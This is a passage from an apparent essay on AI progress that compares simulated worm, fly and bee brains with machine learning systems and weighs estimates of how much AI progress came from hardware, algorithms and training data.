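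The roadmap puts the simulated worm's speed, curvature and rhythm within 15% of a real worm's, but lists the software for checking this as broken. A real worm takes about a second or more to complete one crawling wave, so a 15-millisecond simulation is far too short to establish the rhythm.

Other researchers have got further with single behaviours. According to *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, Zhao and colleagues connected a simulated worm's nervous system, body and environment in 2024, and the simulated worm zigzagged towards attractive targets as real worms do.

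A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how each neuron responds. Researchers can measure those electrical properties directly with electrodes in only about three neurons at a time. They can also film the activity of about 150 neurons in a moving worm, roughly half the total, but the largest set of recordings Zanichelli and colleagues describe has fewer than two images per second.

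A modeller with a perfect wiring diagram would still get some signal routes wrong. In 2023, Randi and colleagues switched on individual neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. Neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they aren't connected to, so the signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict and that a faster computer couldn't reveal.

### A fly that follows smells

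The fruit fly's brain has almost 500 times as many neurons as the worm's nervous system, but researchers have recently made faster progress in modeling it. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned it into a simple simulation in which each neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when the total is high enough. They adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, so that sugar would make the fly extend its proboscis. The model then predicted which other neurons control feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

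Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put a similar model inside a simulated fly body. The model had 172,433 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, and they didn't train it. In arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls, the fly reached 95% of them. It reached only 18% when the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, and a fly that wandered at random reached 7%.

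The researchers wrote the rule for turning by hand, so this does not show that the wiring alone can navigate. The rule compares the smell on the fly's left and right. The simulated mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning, supplies a number that determines whether the fly turns towards the smell or away from it, and how sharply.

In a smaller arena, the fly found none of three odor sources when the researchers disabled its mushroom body, but it found all three when they replaced the mushroom body's output with a constant. So the connectome made the fly attracted to the smell, and the hand-written rule steered it.

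The simulated fly also learned to avoid a smell, but the researchers had to repair the model first. In real flies, a smell activates 5% to 10% of the main cells in the mushroom body. In the simulation it activated 68%, and most of these cells kept firing without any smell. Punishment therefore made the fly avoid the smell even if the two had never occurred together. After the researchers weakened one class of synapses to 15% of their original strength, the fly learned to avoid the smell only when punishment accompanied it.

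Training can make a simulated animal look much more realistic, but this can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements, rewarding it for imitating real flies. Although worms have no legs, the simulated fly walked convincingly. They point out that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because only the translating network was trained.

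They meant this as a warning to neuroscientists. It also suggests that current algorithms, given recordings to imitate, can produce some animal behaviour without anyone understanding the animal.

### As many neurons as a person

Other researchers have simulated far more neurons without a complete connectome to copy. They connected the neurons according to statistical rules or partial maps of the brain.

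| Year and computer | Simulated neurons | Connections | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, IBM's Dawn | 1.6 billion | 9 trillion | Several minutes or more |
| 2012, IBM's Sequoia | 530 billion | Over 100 trillion | 26 minutes |
| 2013, K computer | 1.7 billion | 10 trillion | 40 minutes |
| 2024, a Chinese cluster of 14,012 graphics chips | 86 billion | 48 trillion | 1 to 2 minutes |
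| 2025, Fugaku | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | 32 seconds |

The Fugaku simulation covered only a mouse's cortex but represented each neuron in much more detail than the others did. The 2012 simulation had about six times as many neurons as a human brain. None of the simulations showed intelligent behaviour, and their designers didn't expect any. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the human-scale runs as feasibility tests.

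These simulations are good evidence that a large number of neurons doesn't produce intelligence by itself. They are weaker evidence on whether brain-scale hardware is enough, because a brain with the wrong connections is in effect a computer running the wrong program. Even with the right connections, the simulated brain would have had to learn. At the speed of the 2012 simulation, one simulated year of learning would take about 1,500 years, so the researchers were short of computing power as well as a program.

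Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating the whole brain with simple neurons takes about 10^14 operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough, and four to seven have enough memory, although moving signals between chips could slow the simulation down. But the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, so nobody knows how to connect the neurons in the rest of the simulation.

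### Bees against an image classifier

Copying an animal may be much harder than matching what it can do. A program that recognizes flowers doesn't have to do it the way a bee does.

Cotra had supported her forecast by claiming that computer vision models were about as capable as bees and used similar amounts of computation. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested the claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, which she wrote as guicost. She looked for a task that researchers had given to both bees and computer vision models.

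She chose a 2004 experiment in which bees flew into a maze, saw a picture, and then had to choose among four others. Landing on a picture of the same type, such as a landscape or a plant stem, earned them sugar water. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The experimenters had trained them only to match identical pictures, so the bees had worked out the categories for themselves.

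She compared the bees with a 2019 neural network that could learn a new category from one example. The network chose correctly among five categories 72.8% of the time. She estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% on a five-way test.

The network used about 2×10^7 FLOP per picture. For the bee, Shor applied Carlsmith's method for the human brain to a million neurons and a billion synapses, and counted only the third of the brain that she thought did most of the work. This gave 4×10^9 FLOP/s. She guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose, so each choice takes

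4×10^9 × 5 = 2×10^10 FLOP,

or a thousand times as much as the network.

Shor acknowledged that the comparison favours the machine in several ways. The network can only classify pictures, while the bee also has to fly and navigate. A bee may also recognize the right picture but go somewhere else. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought a fairer ratio would be about 20 to one. Another commenter objected that Shor had left out the computation used to train the network. She had no good way to count the computation involved in the bee's evolution.

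Even with a ratio of 20, the result shows that a computer can match a bee at one visual task with less computing power than the bee's brain has. Machines passed animals in this kind of narrow skill years ago. In 2012, AlexNet sorted photographs into a thousand categories on modest hardware.

Bees may have efficient methods that engineers could borrow. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a model in which a bee's movements while scanning a flower make the flower's pattern easier to recognize, so the bee's brain has less to compute. Fortune (2022) reports Opteran's claim that its bee-inspired navigation software needs only one kilobyte of memory. If the company's claim about its own product is accurate, navigating like a bee mainly requires the right algorithm.

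### Does anyone want an artificial worm?

A lack of interest explains some of the failures. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. OpenWorm lists five pieces of software that it needs before it can improve its model. It estimates that they would take 133 hours of work in total, but in February 2026 it had nobody to lead any of them. An AI company could assign a programmer to the job for a month, but it would gain very little from a simulated worm.

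Researchers trying to reproduce the worm needed measurements of that particular animal. In 2011 they lacked the instruments to observe most of its neurons at work, so more effort wouldn't have been enough. The long history of these attempts therefore provides little evidence about whether AI lacks algorithms.

Robots are a better test, because lack of interest can't explain why they still fall short of mice and squirrels. Warehouse and construction companies would pay a lot for a machine that could climb, grip and find its way around as well as a squirrel, and its designers wouldn't have to copy the animal's neurons. The designers already have computers that far exceed Moravec's estimate for such an animal. Better hands and batteries would help, but the robots also need either far more experience or a way to learn from far less.

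## How much of AI progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms

By 2012 image recognition systems had a large collection of examples to learn from, which robots still lack. The ImageNet competition gave entrants about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, which Ilya Sutskever designed with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, missed the right category in all five of its guesses for about 15% of the test photographs. The next best entry did so for 26%.

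AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that LeCun had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Its designers combined this old design with graphics chips and the ImageNet photographs. People sometimes treat the result as a natural experiment that shows what happens when one input changes, and supporters of each of the four views of the bottleneck can cite it as evidence.

People who think hardware sets the pace can point out that the design was over twenty years old. Training AlexNet on its two graphics cards took at most

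3×10^12 operations per second × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.4×10^18 operations.

At 500 MIPS, the speed of an AI researcher's computer in 1998, the same training would have taken up to 90 years.

People who think AI lacked the right algorithms can answer that every entrant in 2012 could buy the same $500 graphics cards and learned from the same photographs, but the losing entries used different methods. AlexNet's designers also changed the old design by using a simpler formula for each artificial neuron's output, which sped up training, and by switching off random neurons during training to make the network less likely to memorize the photographs.

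The large number of photographs mattered too, because a network with AlexNet's 60 million parameters can memorize a small collection. If better hardware helps people discover algorithms, AlexNet is an example, since cheap chips allowed three people to test an unfashionable method on a large scale.

AlexNet probably needed the chips, the photographs and the method. Because it used all three at once, we can't infer from its success how much each one contributed. To find out, somebody would have to change one and keep the others the same.

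### Holding performance fixed

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and asking how much less computation a later method needs to reach it. If a new method matches an old result with a tenth of the operations, algorithms have become ten times as efficient at that task.

Researchers can also hold the computation fixed and see how much performance improves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates how much more computation the older models would have needed to reach the same score, and finds an improvement by a factor of two to five each year.

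In an early comparison from 2013, Katja Grace studied six fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation, and found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). For chess and Go, she estimated how much a program gained from each doubling of computer speed and credited software with the rest of the improvement. This gives software too much credit if the estimate for hardware is too low. Grace warned that her results were probably optimistic, because people tend to measure fields that are improving quickly.

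Robert Bixby measured software more directly, by comparing old and new versions of commercial programs on the same hardware. The programs solved planning problems in which some quantities have to be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. On 1,892 real problems, they doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, becoming about 680,000 times faster. Computers improved about 1,500-fold in the same period. Bixby ran a company that sold one of these programs, so he had a reason to choose a test that favoured the newer versions. But he also stopped every program after 30,000 seconds, which understated the improvement by making the old versions look faster than they were.

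### Forty-four times less computation

Hernandez and Brown applied the method to neural networks. They trained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to become as accurate as AlexNet. AlexNet had taken 90 passes through the training photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, took four, and each pass needed about half as much computation, so it needed 44 times less computation in total. If chips doubled in power every two years, they improved about 11-fold over the same seven years.

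The 44-fold gain depends partly on small choices. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 passes through its training data, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its designers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks adjusted their weights during training, which often raised the measured gain by two to four times.

A larger problem is that the measurement begins with AlexNet. No earlier program was as accurate, so nobody knows how much computation older methods would have needed to match it, and the measurement leaves out the improvement AlexNet made. Hernandez and Brown suggest that a discovery that makes something possible for the first time may be worth a factor of 100 or more. If so, their figure greatly underestimates progress in algorithms.

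Whether hardware contributed more than algorithms also depends on whether "hardware" means better chips or more of them. The computation in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Chips that doubled in power every two years would have improved only eightfold, so the remaining factor of 37,500 came from spending more and using more chips at once. Algorithms became about 25 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grew

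8 × 37,500 × 25 = 7.5 million times.

Measured in orders of magnitude, 67% of this growth came from larger budgets and more chips, 20% from better algorithms, and 13% from better chips.

### Three times a year, or ten, or sixteen

Algorithms improved faster on other tasks than on image classification, which Cotra had relied on for her forecast. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match an early neural network for translation fell 61-fold in three years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says this is because progress looks slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements, than on hard ones. That may be true in general, but when Hernandez and Brown chose a more accurate image classifier as their target, the computation needed to match it fell slightly more slowly, halving every 17 months instead of every 16.

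In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of language models to fit a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training text and date. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Physical computation grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the same period, so algorithms provided 38% of the growth in effective compute, much more than they had in image recognition.

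The formula assumes that everyone had equally good algorithms at any given time. But companies with the largest computers may also have had the best algorithms, in which case the formula can't separate the effects of the two. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that true growth could be up to nine times slower. Ho has since called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

A second study led by Ho, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its main method gave a sixfold improvement per year, and another statistical method gave a 20-fold improvement. Comparing individual models directly gave about tenfold, with results ranging from twofold to 400-fold.

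Direct comparisons can go badly wrong over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth as much computation to train. A fivefold improvement every month would be

5^12 ≈ 244 million times a year.

Nobody thinks algorithms improved that quickly. OpenAI and xAI had different methods all along, and the two release dates happened to be close together.

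Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made many comparisons of this kind in 2025 and got a median rate of 16-fold a year. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between two and 200. In the Epoch AI article, Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% range of two to 50, though he said this guess could easily change.

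These higher figures measure how quickly later models catch up with earlier ones, which can be easier than going beyond them. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model and took 3% of the computation to train, but Google had to train BERT first. A company with the most capable model has no better model to copy, so distillation helps it less in building a more capable one.

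Most of these estimates also leave out much of the progress in reasoning models, because companies publish little about how much compute they use to train these models. According to one 2025 estimate, early reasoning models improved results on mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

### Better text

If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which appeared nearly six years earlier. Their designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that growth in computation doesn't explain. He thinks much of it came from better training data.

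Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, tested this with his co-author J. Han in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public method for building a language model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using different combinations of method and text. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, researchers were filtering much larger collections from the whole web, using programs trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

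With 10^19 FLOP of training, using the newer text helped as much as 12 times the computation would have, and using the newer model designs helped as much as 3.7 times. Multiplying these would give a 44-fold gain, but when Patel and Han changed both together, they measured an improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

The ten tests used to score the models were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, and a programming test might have favoured different text. Small models probably also benefit most from careful filtering of their training text, because they can't absorb as much. Many design improvements, by contrast, keep very large training runs from breaking down, so their main benefit doesn't show up in experiments on small models.

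The result supports the view that data limits progress, but most of the newer collections came from the same archive of web pages. Researchers had found better ways to choose text from it, and a method for choosing text is a kind of algorithm, though they can't keep getting better data from a fixed archive forever.

### An advantage that grows with the computer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the models then needed to perform as well. Most improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as one without them. Even after adding outside estimates for improvements they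 hadn't tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

They explained most of the rest by comparing models of different sizes. After 2017, the transformer replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The avoidable part of the LSTM's loss fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.067. The transformer's fell faster, with an exponent of −0.093.

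The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computation. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computation as the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimate that switching to the transformer had the same effect as using 352 times as much computation.

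A second change also helped mainly at large scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had advised using most of any extra computation to train a larger model. Hoffmann's team later found that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, which contributed another factor of 3.7. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the gains total about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of that, measured in orders of magnitude.

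That total is very uncertain, because the experiments with LSTMs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the computation in the runs they were meant to explain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 36,000. In either case, the two changes would still account for most of the total. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for changes in the exponents and found almost none, but it relied on published results from models that differed in many other ways. The controlled experiments are better evidence on this point, as long as the pattern in small models continues in large ones.

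### Why there is no single share

The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters. It gives the share of growth in effective compute that came from algorithms and data, with growth measured in orders of magnitude. It assumes that physical computation grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, the average for notable AI models.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Share from algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|
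| *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, small models | 1.57 times | 24% |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | 34% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 44% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 56% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 62% |
| Scher's median | 16 times | 66% |

Better measurements would narrow this range but still couldn't produce one correct share. Suppose an old method's loss falls as computation to the power −0.05, a new method's falls with an exponent of −0.06, and the two are equally good at 10^15 FLOP. With C operations, the new method does as well as the old one would with

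10^15 × (C / 10^15)^(0.06/0.05) operations,

so it is worth (C / 10^15)^0.2 times as much computation.

| Computation used | What the new method is worth |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 1 times the computation |
| 10^18 | 4 times |
| 10^21 | 16 times |
| 10^24 | 63 times |

Suppose a company goes from the old method at 10^15 FLOP to the new method at 10^24 FLOP. Matching that performance with the old method would take 6.3×10^25 FLOP. The company ends up with the same model whichever change it makes first, but the order affects how much credit algorithms get. If it gets the larger computer first, the computer provides a billionfold increase and the new method then adds a factor of 63, so algorithms get 17% of the credit. If it adopts the new method first, it gains nothing until the larger computer arrives, so hardware gets all the credit.

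Algorithms are important even when their share is 17% or zero. Without the new method, the company would have to pay for 63 times as much computation. If the old method had stopped improving at some point, as Kosoy thought Eliza would, no amount of computation would be enough.

The answer also depends on which older method we compare with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture of experts, a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. If companies keep training larger models of this kind, the models' advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The same models therefore make algorithmic progress look rapid in the first comparison and absent in the second.

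A university laboratory and a large AI company could therefore correctly give different answers. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have increased training efficiency only about 20-fold, while chips improved about 32-fold. For a company training its largest model, the same algorithms increased efficiency by a factor of thousands.

### Hanson's question

After Grace published her results, Hanson asked why algorithms so often improve at about the same rate as hardware. Chip designers and programmers work on different problems, so there is no obvious reason for them to progress at the same rate.

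The later measurements don't agree as closely as Grace's did. The table compares them by how many times algorithms doubled in efficiency for each doubling in chip power.

| What researchers measured | Gain from algorithms | Gain from chips | Algorithm doublings per chip doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning problems, over 21 years | 680,000 times | 1,500 times | 1.8 |
| Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 44 times | 11 times | 1.6 |
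| Language models, over about a decade | 22,000 times | 32 times | 2.9 |
| Small language models at 10^16 FLOP, over about a decade | 20 times | 32 times | 0.9 |

Some of the similarity between the rates of algorithmic and hardware progress may come from the choice of fields. Researchers don't spend years measuring progress on a problem where there hasn't been any, and they probably wouldn't describe a problem that a single idea solved all at once as having a rate of progress. That leaves fields that improved steadily, and their rates can't differ enormously from hardware's.

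Hardware growth can also steadily raise measured efficiency without any new discoveries. In the example with exponents of −0.05 and −0.06, if computation grows 4.1 times a year, the new method's advantage over the old one grows by a factor of 4.1^0.2, or about 33% a year. Someone who measured this gain without knowing its cause might conclude that researchers were continually finding better algorithms, even though they had found only one and used it on increasingly large computers.

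This can't explain the planning programs, because Bixby's comparison held the hardware fixed. Faster computers may still have helped the programs' developers test more ideas, or encouraged them to look for methods that suit larger machines, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest happened with language models.

Ho wrote in February 2026 that AI models had kept improving over the previous year even though training compute hadn't grown much. He thought better data was a more likely reason than methods whose advantage grows with scale. This suggests that hardware growth isn't the only source of progress, and that researchers can keep improving models for a while without much larger training runs. However, one year is a short test, and companies don't publish how much computation went into many of their recent models.
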